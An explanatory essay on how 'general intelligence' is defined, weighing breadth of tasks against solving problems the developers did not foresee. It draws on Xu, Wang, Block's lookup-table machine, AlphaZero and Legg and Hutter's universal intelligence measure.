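# Two definitions of general intelligence: doing many tasks, and solving problems the developers did not foresee

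## The two definitions and the claim that each is necessary but not sufficient

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose intelligence extends beyond any single task or field. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a program that reads X-rays. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and several colleagues popularized it in the following decade through a book and a series of conferences. Goertzel (2023) recounts this history in *Generative AI vs. AGI* and acknowledges that the term still has several related meanings and no precise, accepted definition. Much of the disagreement is over the word "general", which some researchers take to mean that a system can do many different tasks and others take to mean that it can solve problems its developers did not foresee.

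Two imaginary machines illustrate the difference between the two definitions of general intelligence. One is an office program whose programmers wrote a separate routine for each of a thousand jobs. It fills in tax forms, plans delivery routes, checks spelling and plays chess, but if a user asks for any other job, it prints an error message. The other is a warehouse robot built to carry parcels along marked lanes. One night a burst pipe floods the lanes, and after some false starts the robot lays pallets end to end and carries the parcels across them. The office program does far more jobs, but the robot solved a problem that its makers had written no routine for.

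Xu (2024) wrote in *What is Meant by AGI?* that some researchers take "general" to mean "capable of solving a wide range of tasks or problems" (the breadth definition). Others take it to mean "capable of solving problems that are not predetermined or realized by developers" (the unforeseen-problem definition). Xu called both views correct and argued that "both of them are necessary but insufficient for general intelligence".

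He puts no number on "wide", and "realized" could mean "thought of" or "carried out". The earlier paper *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (Xu and Ren, 2022) suggests "thought of", because it held that an AGI should solve problems unknown to both the system and its developers. Today, "developers" has to cover everyone whose choices shape a system before it meets a problem, including the people who write its code, choose its training data or build its harness (the software that gives a model observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions).

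The two definitions also require different evidence. An examiner can apply the breadth definition with the system and a list of tasks. For the unforeseen-problem definition, the examiner must also find out what the developers knew and what they put into the system, which is often much harder.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" commit Xu to

A condition is necessary if nothing qualifies without it, and sufficient if everything that meets it qualifies. A traditional safe-deposit box has two locks, and the customer holds one key and the bank the other. Each key is necessary to open the box, but neither is sufficient. Some conditions are sufficient without being necessary. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first book on AGI, Pennachin and Goertzel described the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation,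 as such a condition. In their view, a machine that passed would be generally intelligent, but a generally intelligent machine could still be bad at imitating people.

Xu's one sentence therefore contains four claims, and each would fall to a different kind of finding.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Breadth is necessary | One generally intelligent system that cannot do a wide range of tasks |
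| Solving unforeseen problems is necessary | One generally intelligent system that fails whenever its developers did not specify or foresee the problem |
| Breadth is not sufficient | A showing that every system with a wide range of tasks is generally intelligent |
| Solving unforeseen problems is not sufficient | A showing that every system that solves such problems is generally intelligent |

A single example is enough to refute a claim of necessity or to establish a claim of insufficiency. A critic who wants to refute a claim of insufficiency has to rule out every possible example. Xu's two insufficiency claims are therefore easier to defend than his two necessity claims, provided that people can agree on the examples.

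That proviso matters because someone who defines general intelligence as breadth makes breadth both necessary and sufficient, and no example will change their mind. The four claims have content only if there is some independent way to tell which systems are generally intelligent. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, where Xu also works, distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research. He judges working definitions by four standards taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A critic who says that the office program is plainly not intelligent is appealing to common usage. Xu is appealing to fruitfulness when he complains that a definition steers research towards piecemeal solutions.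 An example can therefore count against a definition on one standard but not on another.

The breadth definition also depends on what "capable" means. Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last revised February 2026), repeats his and Goertzel's 2007 statement that an AGI need not be able to solve every kind of problem, but has the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". On that reading, a system could leave the laboratory with almost no skills and still satisfy the definition, because it could learn them. If "capable" means able to do the tasks now, the same system fails. The claim that breadth is necessary is much easier to defend if "capable" includes being able to learn the tasks.

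Xu also does not say that the two conditions are together sufficient for general intelligence. He gives only a few lines of argument that each is necessary but not sufficient, mostly about breadth, and then offers his own definition.

### Adaptation to an open environment

Xu defines general intelligence as the capability of an information system "to adapt to the open environment with limited computational resources", and an AGI as a computer that has this capability and also satisfies "certain principles".

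In *adaptation*, a system's observed performance on some measure tends to improve while its surroundings stay relatively stable, and its internal state changes in certain directions rather than merely drifting. Xu takes it as an axiom that a system that cannot learn is not intelligent, however hard the problems it solves. A calculator therefore has no intelligence, and neither does a program that finds answers by trying every possibility. Xu accepts the odd-sounding consequence that a typical machine-learning system, such as a neural network, has some intelligence while training adjusts it but none during testing, when its internal settings no longer change.

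*Limited resources* means finite memory and finite speed. Xu includes this condition because a general-purpose system will eventually meet more data than it can store and will have to forget some of it sensibly. A theory that assumes unlimited memory does not address this problem. Xu concedes that the condition is trivial for single-purpose programs, since every real machine is finite.

An *open environment* is one where the range of problems is not fixed in advance. The system occupies a small region of the world and has no information about what lies beyond it. Its surroundings may change, even fundamentally, and regularities it has learned may stop holding. The earlier paper by Xu and Ren contrasts three environments. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, faces an environment that is artificial, simple and closed. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image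 recognition, comes from the actual world and is complex, but it is also closed because developers can work through its problems one by one. People live in an environment that is actual, complex and open. Complexity and openness are thus separate properties, and a very hard test can still be closed.

Xu deliberately leaves the *principles* unspecified to accommodate whatever researchers still dispute, including whether an intelligent system must have perception, planning or emotion, reason with symbols, or resemble the brain. Some researchers would require no principles at all, and Xu reads Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" proposal that way. This openness makes the definition easy to accept but hard to apply, because two people who endorse it can assume different principles and so disagree about whether a particular machine qualifies.

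Under this definition, the office program has no intelligence at all, because it never changes through experience. The robot would count as intelligent if it handled the next flood better than the last, but the story leaves this out.

### What Xu takes from Wang

Xu describes his definition as almost equivalent to an older one by Wang. Wang considers an information-processing system intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He explains this condition through three requirements. The system is finite, so it has to manage its limited memory and processing time. It works in real time, so new tasks may arrive at any moment and answers lose value the longer they take. It is also open, so nobody restricts the content of the information or tasks it may receive.

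"Insufficient" is stricter than "limited". A system with limited resources can get by if it accepts only tasks it can already handle, but Wang's conditions rule this out. Xu used "limited" in his definition of plain intelligence because he wanted ordinary machine learning to qualify. For *general* intelligence, he adds the open environment, which restores Wang's stronger condition because a finite system facing unbounded problems will always be short of knowledge and time. The requirement to work in real time goes into the blank for principles, since not all researchers accept it.

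Wang and Xu also differ, more subtly, over adaptation. Wang treats it as an attempt, which an observer should judge by the system's past experience, because a system may adapt properly and still do worse if the future turns out unlike the past. Xu adds an outward sign that a tester can measure, which is improvement under stable conditions. Neither man defines intelligence by the number of problems solved. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", such as an animal's instincts, though he grants that instinct is often simpler and more efficient in an unchanging environment.

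*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how people speak of animals and human experts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more fundamentally that a definition with adaptation as its key measure cannot truly be general. It also rejects definitions that cover every computable task, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for any of them. This second argument has little force against Xu's definition, which requires only that a system be able to learn what it meets and already includes the finite budget. The objection to adaptation is largely a dispute over whether "general" can describe a system that is able to acquire many skills, or only one that already has them.

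### General systems and general algorithms

Xu's list of earlier descriptions of AGI includes one that separates a general system from a general algorithm. People can apply a general algorithm to many problems, but they must set up a new solver each time. For example, the standard procedure for training a neural network can produce a translator, a Go player or a weather model, but for each one people must gather data, choose what the network should optimize and start a new training run. A general system has to deal with new problems itself, without anyone changing its source code after release.

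The distinction matters because the range of tasks a system performs can depend partly on its developers' intelligence. If a company's engineers use one algorithm to build fifty products, the versatility belongs to the algorithm and the engineers together. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes the whole turn to narrow AI as a similar shift, from building systems that have intelligence to using the programmer's intelligence on one problem after another.

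It is debatable where the developers' contribution ends. Xu draws the line at the source code. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sets a much stricter test and calls a system narrow if a human has to intervene whenever new circumstances require it to behave differently. If a firm moves a language model from legal work to medical work by writing new instructions for it, the model passes Xu's test because no one changed its code. For Kriuk, the person who wrote the instructions did the adapting, so the model is still narrow, however many tasks it covers. It is unclear whether a new harness for a new job counts as a change to the system's code, and therefore whether a system that needs one passes Xu's test.

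### Where the two definitions come from

The breadth definition comes from comparing machines with people. Wang quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who in 1976 described general intelligent action as having the same scope as human action. He also cites Nils Nilsson's 2005 "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes a version that doesn't mention people, "doing well at a broad range of tasks".

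Companies have since adopted the same form. Fletcher and Vu Khan compare the wordings in *Pathways to AGI* (2026). OpenAI's charter requires a machine to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", Google DeepMind requires it to be at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", and a Microsoft statement requires it to match human performance at all tasks. These definitions differ in whether a machine must match people or beat them, and none specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) replaces such phrases with a score that gives each broad ability an equal weight of ten percent, expressly to favour breadth.

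The unforeseen-problem definition developed mainly among the researchers who popularized the term AGI. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, equated general intelligence with "the ability to learn anything". Goertzel says a generally intelligent system should handle problems and situations "quite different from those anticipated by its creators". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a related definition from François Chollet, who is best known for a set of puzzles meant to test this ability. He says an AGI solves novel problems for which it was "neither explicitly designed nor trained".

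Few of these writers offered the requirement as an alternative to breadth. Goertzel lists it beside the ability to carry out a variety of tasks in a variety of contexts, and presents both as points of reasonably broad agreement. In their introduction to a volume on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel combine the two, describing a general-purpose capability that also generalizes to "fundamentally new areas". Xu also asked for both, and his addition was to say explicitly that neither is enough on its own.

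Goertzel's view of the language models of mid-2023 shows how a system can do many tasks and still fail the second requirement. He called the models "closed-scope" because, although they covered a wider range of tasks than any one person does, he thought that range was fixed and drawn from what people had already put on the internet. Their breadth was impressive, but he considered them still narrow AI when judged on what lay outside that range.

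Breadth and the unforeseen do not exhaust the field either. Kriuk sorts definitions of AGI into four families and finds a weakness in each:

- Task-breadth definitions ask whether a system can do any intellectual task that a human can. A very large pile of narrow abilities can come close to satisfying them.
- Task-transfer definitions ask whether it can *learn* any such task from a reasonable amount of experience. They leave open whether reading a prompt counts as learning, or only retraining does.
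- Capability-ensemble definitions list faculties such as memory, planning and social understanding, and the list is never complete.
- Unifying-mechanism definitions look for one underlying process that gives rise to all the rest. The candidates tend to be impossible to compute or too abstract to test.

The breadth definition belongs to the task-breadth family. Xu's replacement is closest to task transfer, though its principles also allow for a unifying mechanism. The unforeseen-problem definition does not fit exactly into any of the four families, because none of them mentions what the developers knew. For example, if a system learned a hundred new tasks from a curriculum its developers had drawn up, there would be a good case for calling it generally intelligent under a task-transfer definition, even though it had not yet faced a problem its developers did not foresee.

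## Arguments from counterexamples

### Breadth is not sufficient

Xu argues that breadth is not sufficient for general intelligence, because a system can solve many problems without learning anything if programmers tell it how to solve them. He is criticizing Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" proposal, which grades systems by how many tasks they can do and how well. He objects that under such a definition, the best route to AGI might be to write a special program for each problem and put all the programs on one computer. The collection might perform very well, but we might still learn little from it about how our own minds work.

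Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, compares two machines. The designers of the first already know the best solution for every environment it will face, so they build it to recognize each environment and apply the stored solution. The second starts with no stored solutions, so it has to generate candidates and compare how well they work. The first machine performs better, but Torres Montoya considers only the second intelligent. Counting tasks can therefore be a misleading way to judge intelligence because, as Torres Montoya (2020) points out in *Computational principles of intelligence*, a system that does two jobs may simply contain more hardcoded answers than a system that does one.

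The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite, though enormous, number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a large, clever and well-funded team of programmers who pick out every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record all these conversations on tape. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recordings that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints the second line. When the user answers, the machine finds the recordings that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them.

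This machine can talk for an hour on any subject. Block argues that the same method would work for a robot, provided that its senses have finite precision. The robot could then act in any situation as a person would, so its range of tasks would be as wide as a person's. But Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it exhibits is its programmers'. It also fails the unforeseen-problem definition, because the programmers thought of every conversation in advance. Philosophers now call the machine "Blockhead". According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses in the philosophy of AI begin from Block's conclusion that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

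One objection is that Block's reasoning would make machine intelligence impossible, because people design every machine. Block replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is its own even though its parents did much to produce it. His lookup machine is different because a programmer thought of every clever pun it makes and put it on the tape.

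Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", which people ordinarily apply on the basis of behaviour. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he found in a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops treating the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

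Block also considers the objection that nobody could build his machine. He cites an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the tape has to hold 10^1500 conversations, which is more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence.

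That reply is enough to refute a definition, but it leaves open what breadth shows about machines that people can build. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, distinguishes memorizing from knowing. A system memorizes if its description gets longer as the number of answers it can give increases. It knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of answers grows without limit. For example, a multiplication table needs a new entry for every pair of numbers, whereas a short set of rules covers them all. Choi measures the difference with a ratio called intelligence density:

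density = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and C is the length of its full description in bits. Choi applies this to a lookup machine for conversations of only 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The table has 10^400 entries of roughly 1,300 bits each, which is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. So log N is about 1,300, C is about 10^403, and the density is effectively zero.

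A real machine with the range of Block's therefore could not work by retrieving stored answers, as Block's does. Great breadth is good evidence that a real machine is doing more than this, even though breadth does not by definition make the machine intelligent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly calls it highly implausible that language models work as lookup tables in the cases it discusses.

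Xu's collection of programs avoids the problem of size, because each program can contain a proper procedure and so know its own domain in Choi's sense. But every new domain requires another program, so the collection's description grows with the number of domains. If we apply Choi's test to whole tasks instead of single answers, the collection fails, as the lookup table does. Choi and Xu still disagree about the individual programs. A fixed set of multiplication rules knows multiplication by Choi's criterion, but Xu would say it has no intelligence because it cannot learn.

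*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that its inner processes do not matter. If so, a better test of behaviour might be enough to exclude the machine. Such a test could ask about this year's news, since a tape made last year contains no informed answer. Block replies that an intelligent castaway would have no answer either, and that the programmers could update the tape. But a castaway who reads a newspaper is better informed in every later conversation. If somebody told the machine the news, it could respond sensibly during that hour-long conversation, because the tape includes such exchanges, but its next conversation would start from the same tape unless the programmers updated it.

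For a fixed set of tasks, an employer or a regulator can reasonably ignore how a system produces its results. A collection of programs that does an accountant's work saves the same money and can do the same damage as any other system that does that work. Neither Block nor Xu needs to deny this, and Torres Montoya agrees that systems with fixed knowledge can have great practical value, for example in reading medical images. However, usefulness and danger also depend on what a system will do when its tasks change. Torres Montoya notes that narrow systems fail at seemingly basic tasks outside their specialty, so two systems with the same record on a thousand tasks can perform quite differently on the next one. The dangers can also differ, because inspectors could in principle list what each program in the collection does, but could not do the same for a system that works out its own solutions.

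### Solving unforeseen problems is not sufficient

Xu does not argue directly that solving unforeseen problems is insufficient for general intelligence, but his axiom about learning implies that a brute-force search program has no intelligence. The claim follows if such a program can solve problems that its developers did not foresee.

Turing (1950) illustrates exhaustive search with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try 51, 52 and so on until it reaches 81, which works because 8 plus 1 is 9 and 9 squared is 81. The programmer does not need to know the answer. If users can enter their own ranges and conditions, the programmer does not need to have foreseen their problems either. The program does not learn from earlier problems, so it works through each new one in the same way.

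A defender of the unforeseen-problem definition can reply that the programmer did foresee this *kind* of problem. The program needs a list of candidates and a way to check each one, and the programmer provided for both. The reply shows that "unforeseen" can have at least three meanings:

- **An unforeseen instance** is a new case of a kind of problem that the developers planned for, such as a sum that nobody has typed into a calculator before.
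- **An unforeseen solution** is an answer or method that the developers did not expect, to a problem that they did specify.
- **An unforeseen kind of problem** is one that the developers did not provide for at all, such as the flooded lanes in the example of the warehouse robot.

Exhaustive search shows that solving unforeseen instances is not sufficient. Almost every useful program does so, including a calculator.

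AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, found solutions its developers did not foresee. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of a game. The program begins by playing randomly against itself. A neural network takes a board position, assigns a probability to each move and estimates the likely result. A search procedure uses these estimates to choose moves, and the program adjusts the network based on the outcome of each game. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

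AlphaZero's developers did not supply its style of play. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in its games that do not appear in human games. Four top grandmasters performed better after studying chess concepts that the researchers extracted from AlphaZero. AlphaZero is also not a lookup table in Block's sense, since no programmer thought of its moves. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) considers Block's objection much less plausible against AlphaGo, an earlier self-learning program from the same company.

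Even so, AlphaZero's developers chose the game, wrote its rules into the program and defined what counted as winning. They trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that learned chess cannot play shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero learns during training, so Xu's axiom does not exclude it, but it lacks general intelligence because each copy faces only one closed environment. It is a counterexample only if an unforeseen solution satisfies the unforeseen-problem definition.

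Living things are harder to classify because they have no developers in the ordinary sense. Torres Montoya mentions that a slime mould can solve a maze by exploring many paths at once. Nobody designed the slime mould to solve mazes, so it seems to have solved an unforeseen kind of problem. But by the same reasoning, any organism that finds food has done so too. Treating natural selection as the developer does not help, because natural selection involves no foresight and every problem would still count as unforeseen.

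A better test is an organism that adapts within a single niche, such as a hypothetical pond animal that learns where food collects as the water rises and falls but can learn nothing else. Xu allows that even a microbe may be intelligent if it can learn, so he could call this animal intelligent, but few people would call it *generally* intelligent. Biology gives us reason to expect such specialists, because an organism that becomes better suited to one niche often becomes less suited to others.

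None of these examples affects the most demanding version of the definition, which requires a system to repeatedly solve unforeseen kinds of problems in many unrelated fields. It is hard to think of a real system that could do this and still lack general intelligence, but the words "in many unrelated fields" add breadth to the condition. The only counterexample to this version here is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed, which, like Block's machine, nobody could build. It could run every possible program until one produced an answer that passed a check, and it would learn nothing. Xu would also exclude it because he requires finite resources. Xu's claim therefore holds for unforeseen instances, for unforeseen solutions and for a single unforeseen kind of problem.

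### Is breadth necessary?

A counterexample to this claim would be a generally intelligent system that cannot do a wide range of tasks. Humans are a surprising candidate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, argues that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Evolution equipped them for tasks that mattered to their survival, such as walking and seeing. These tasks are easy for people but hard for computers, while chess is hard for people but easy for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, yet ordinary software beats him easily, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

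LeCun also argued this in public in December 2025, in an exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that was reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said that people play chess badly because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain comes close to being such a system. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

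Goldfeder and colleagues respond that this theoretical ability is irrelevant because people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Xu's definition supports LeCun here, because it requires a system to work with limited resources and so gives no credit for what a brain could do with unlimited memory. But Xu's breadth condition requires only a "wide" range of tasks, and a share of all possible problems is a poor measure of width. Goldfeder and colleagues do not use that measure for their own proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they limit to tasks with some utility in order to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless ones. People can do a wide range of useful tasks.

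Human intelligence also fails as a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires breadth. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human intelligence is not general, then it is not an example of general intelligence without breadth. If they are wrong, it is both general and broad.

Turing's "child machine" is a more serious difficulty for the first definition. He suggested that engineers build something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped it would start with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". On its first day such a machine could do almost nothing, and a narrow tax program would beat it on any list of tasks. If the machine could eventually learn everything an educated adult knows, many people would say that it had general intelligence from the start. If they are right, a machine can have general intelligence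 before it can do many tasks.

A defender of breadth can read "capable" to include what a system can learn to do. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise sort definitions of AGI by whether a system can do tasks immediately or can learn to do them. The child machine has breadth in the second sense. Block makes a related distinction between a disposition and a capacity. A paralysed person may be unable to show any intelligent behaviour but keeps the capacity for it, because they lack only a means of expression. By the same reasoning, a model without a harness that lets it send email or control a robot may have a wider range than it can demonstrate.

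This reading protects the claim that breadth is necessary but makes it less informative. Xu says that a system that can adapt to an open environment can learn a wide range of tasks, so breadth in this sense follows directly from his definition. An examiner can no longer rule out general intelligence just because a system performs badly on a long list of tasks, and must also decide how much time and teaching to allow. A machine that needed a century of lessons for each new skill could in principle learn anything but would be of little use. Goldfeder and colleagues address this by measuring mainly how quickly a system acquires new skills. The claim is most plausible if breadth means being able to learn many different tasks in a reasonable time.

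### Is solving unforeseen problems necessary?

Xu has two reasons for thinking so. One is that if developers know the problems in advance, some specialized system will probably always do better on them than any general system. This is related to the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. Xu concludes that an AGI's problems must not be fixed in advance.

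Even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow. The premise implies that a general system would be a poor choice for a fixed set of problems, but the system could still be generally intelligent, just as a family doctor is still a doctor even though a heart surgeon is better at heart surgery.

AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish does not refute Xu's premise, because the copy that won was itself a specialist that had practised only chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong, but the generality belonged to the algorithm, which worked for three games. The match shows that a learned specialist can beat a hand-tuned one built on methods that experts had refined for decades. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits the premise better. Goldfeder and colleagues use it as an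 example of what developers can achieve by designing and training a system for a single scientific task.

According to Torres Montoya, the purpose of general intelligence is to find *a* solution and, where necessary, to build an efficient narrow one. A general system can beat a specialist only by creating a better specialist. This gives Xu a stronger argument than his own, because somebody has to solve each problem before a special system for it can exist. If developers always do that work, the system's performance does not show that it could solve the problems itself.

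Xu's other reason is the "AI effect", in which people doubt that a machine is intelligent after it solves a problem they had thought required intelligence. Xu's explanation is that people notice the developers solved the problem and the machine only carried out their solution. An AGI would avoid this doubt by solving problems that nobody had solved for it.

But people may raise their standards whenever machines improve, and a change of standards is not evidence of what general intelligence requires. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. His remark is consistent with either explanation. These models acquired most of their abilities through training, so Xu's explanation does not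 fit them as well as it fits a hand-written chess program. But Vinyals also said that they still could not learn from experience or make real breakthroughs, which is close to what Xu thinks is missing. In the same article, LeCun paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

A harder case for Xu is a machine that does every task people care about, all of which its developers foresaw. It can care for patients, run factories and write novels. Torres Montoya says a system with good stored solutions for its full range of environments does not *need* intelligence. Someone who accepts the breadth definition would say this machine is as generally intelligent as anything could be. Since both sides agree about everything the machine does, their only disagreement is about what to call it.

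However, the machine in this example must still solve unforeseen instances of tasks such as caring for patients, because each patient has a different history and different symptoms. Choi argues that a finite system cannot store a separate answer for every question in an open-ended domain. The claim of necessity therefore holds in at least this weak sense. Whether the machine must also solve unforeseen *kinds* of problem depends on whether the list of tasks ever changes. If a new disease or industry appears and the developers have to update the machine, it no longer does everything people care about. If nothing new ever appears, the machine would never use an ability to solve new kinds of problem.

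Xu can still say that a machine without this ability lacks general intelligence, just as a car without brakes is defective even if it never has to stop. That is a reasonable way to use the term, and it suits research on machines for an unpredictable world, but his two reasons do not require others to adopt it.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

If no machine can solve problems its developers did not foresee, then a definition that requires this rules out AGI. People usually trace this worry to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Turing quotes her remark that the machine could not originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

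Turing agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but he says this does not show that such machines are impossible. He answers the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that human originality may also grow from teaching or from well-known general principles. He then considers the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and reports that machines surprise him "with great frequency", often because he has calculated carelessly what they will do. He thinks the objection rests on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

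This reply shows that people can give orders without knowing where they will lead, but not that a machine can solve an unforeseen kind of problem, because it is easy to write a program that surprises people. Turing had written a short program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to a new number. The program did exactly what he had ordered, even though an observer could not predict its output.

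Turing's later discussion of learning machines is a better answer to Lovelace. He says that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. The machine's basic rules stay the same but let it acquire and change other rules through experience, much as a country can change its laws under a lasting constitution. People order the machine to learn, and what it learns depends partly on what happens to it. For example, AlphaZero's developers specified how it would learn chess, but not the ideas that grandmasters later studied in its play. Lovelace's remark therefore does not rule out unforeseen solutions, though it leaves open how far learning can extend a machine's abilities beyond the kinds of problem its developers had in mind.

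### Are the two conditions together sufficient?

The table gives an example of each combination of the two conditions. A problem counts as unforeseen only if the developers did not foresee that kind of problem. The adult's parents and teachers count as the adult's developers.

| | Solves unforeseen kinds of problem | Solves only foreseen kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide range of tasks** | An educated adult | Xu's collection of special programs |
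| **Narrow range of tasks** | The warehouse robot that bridged the flood | A trained copy of AlphaZero that plays only chess |

Meeting both conditions does not seem to be enough for general intelligence, even though the adult, the only example that most people would call generally intelligent, meets both. Suppose that an engineer installs the office program, with its thousand fixed routines, in the warehouse robot. The combined machine satisfies both conditions, because it can do a wide range of tasks and can solve an unforeseen problem when a pipe bursts. But it can improvise only with parcels, so it prints an error message if someone hands it an unfamiliar tax form.

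The obvious repair is to require a system to solve unforeseen kinds of problem across a wide range of fields. This excludes the combined machine, but not a machine that can deal with a flood, an unfamiliar tax form or a new disease and then returns to exactly its original state. It would make as many false starts on a second flood as on the first. Someone who judges systems only by performance could accept this machine as generally intelligent. Xu might accept that it adapts while it works on each problem, but he expects an intelligent system in stable conditions to improve from one problem to the next, and this machine never would.

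Requiring lasting improvement would exclude the forgetful machine, but Block has an example that meets that requirement too. He imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every elementary particle in a person's body and uses the results to control a robot. The robot would behave exactly as the person would, so it would learn new jobs and cope with unfamiliar problems. Block thinks the computer is not intelligent, because it is only calculating the paths of particles, though he admits that this view needs more discussion. Many people would reply that a perfect simulation of someone learning does learn. But if Block is right, breadth, success with unforeseen problems and lasting improvement are not enough for intelligence even together, and the missing requirement would have to come from the principles that Xu left unspecified.

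## Mathematical measures of breadth

### Universal intelligence

Applying the breadth definition precisely requires deciding which tasks count and how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt to settle both questions with an equation, in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed what psychologists and AI researchers had written about intelligence and condensed it into an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave each part of the phrase a mathematical meaning.

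An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins while the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and the agent keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. With biased coins, a good agent notices the bias after some rounds and changes its guess. The rewards also define the goal, so the same framework covers coin-guessing, chess and running a warehouse. The agent's score is:

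Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into a choice of next action.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay a total reward of more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
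- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a chosen *reference machine*, which is roughly a choice of programming language.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, it counts for 1/1,024 as much.

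Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights could not add up to 1. They also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Agents that reason this way score higher on average when simple environments have more weight.

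An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds in it.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Hutter therefore present the equation as a definition, not a practical test. They suggest approximating Υ by running an agent in a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

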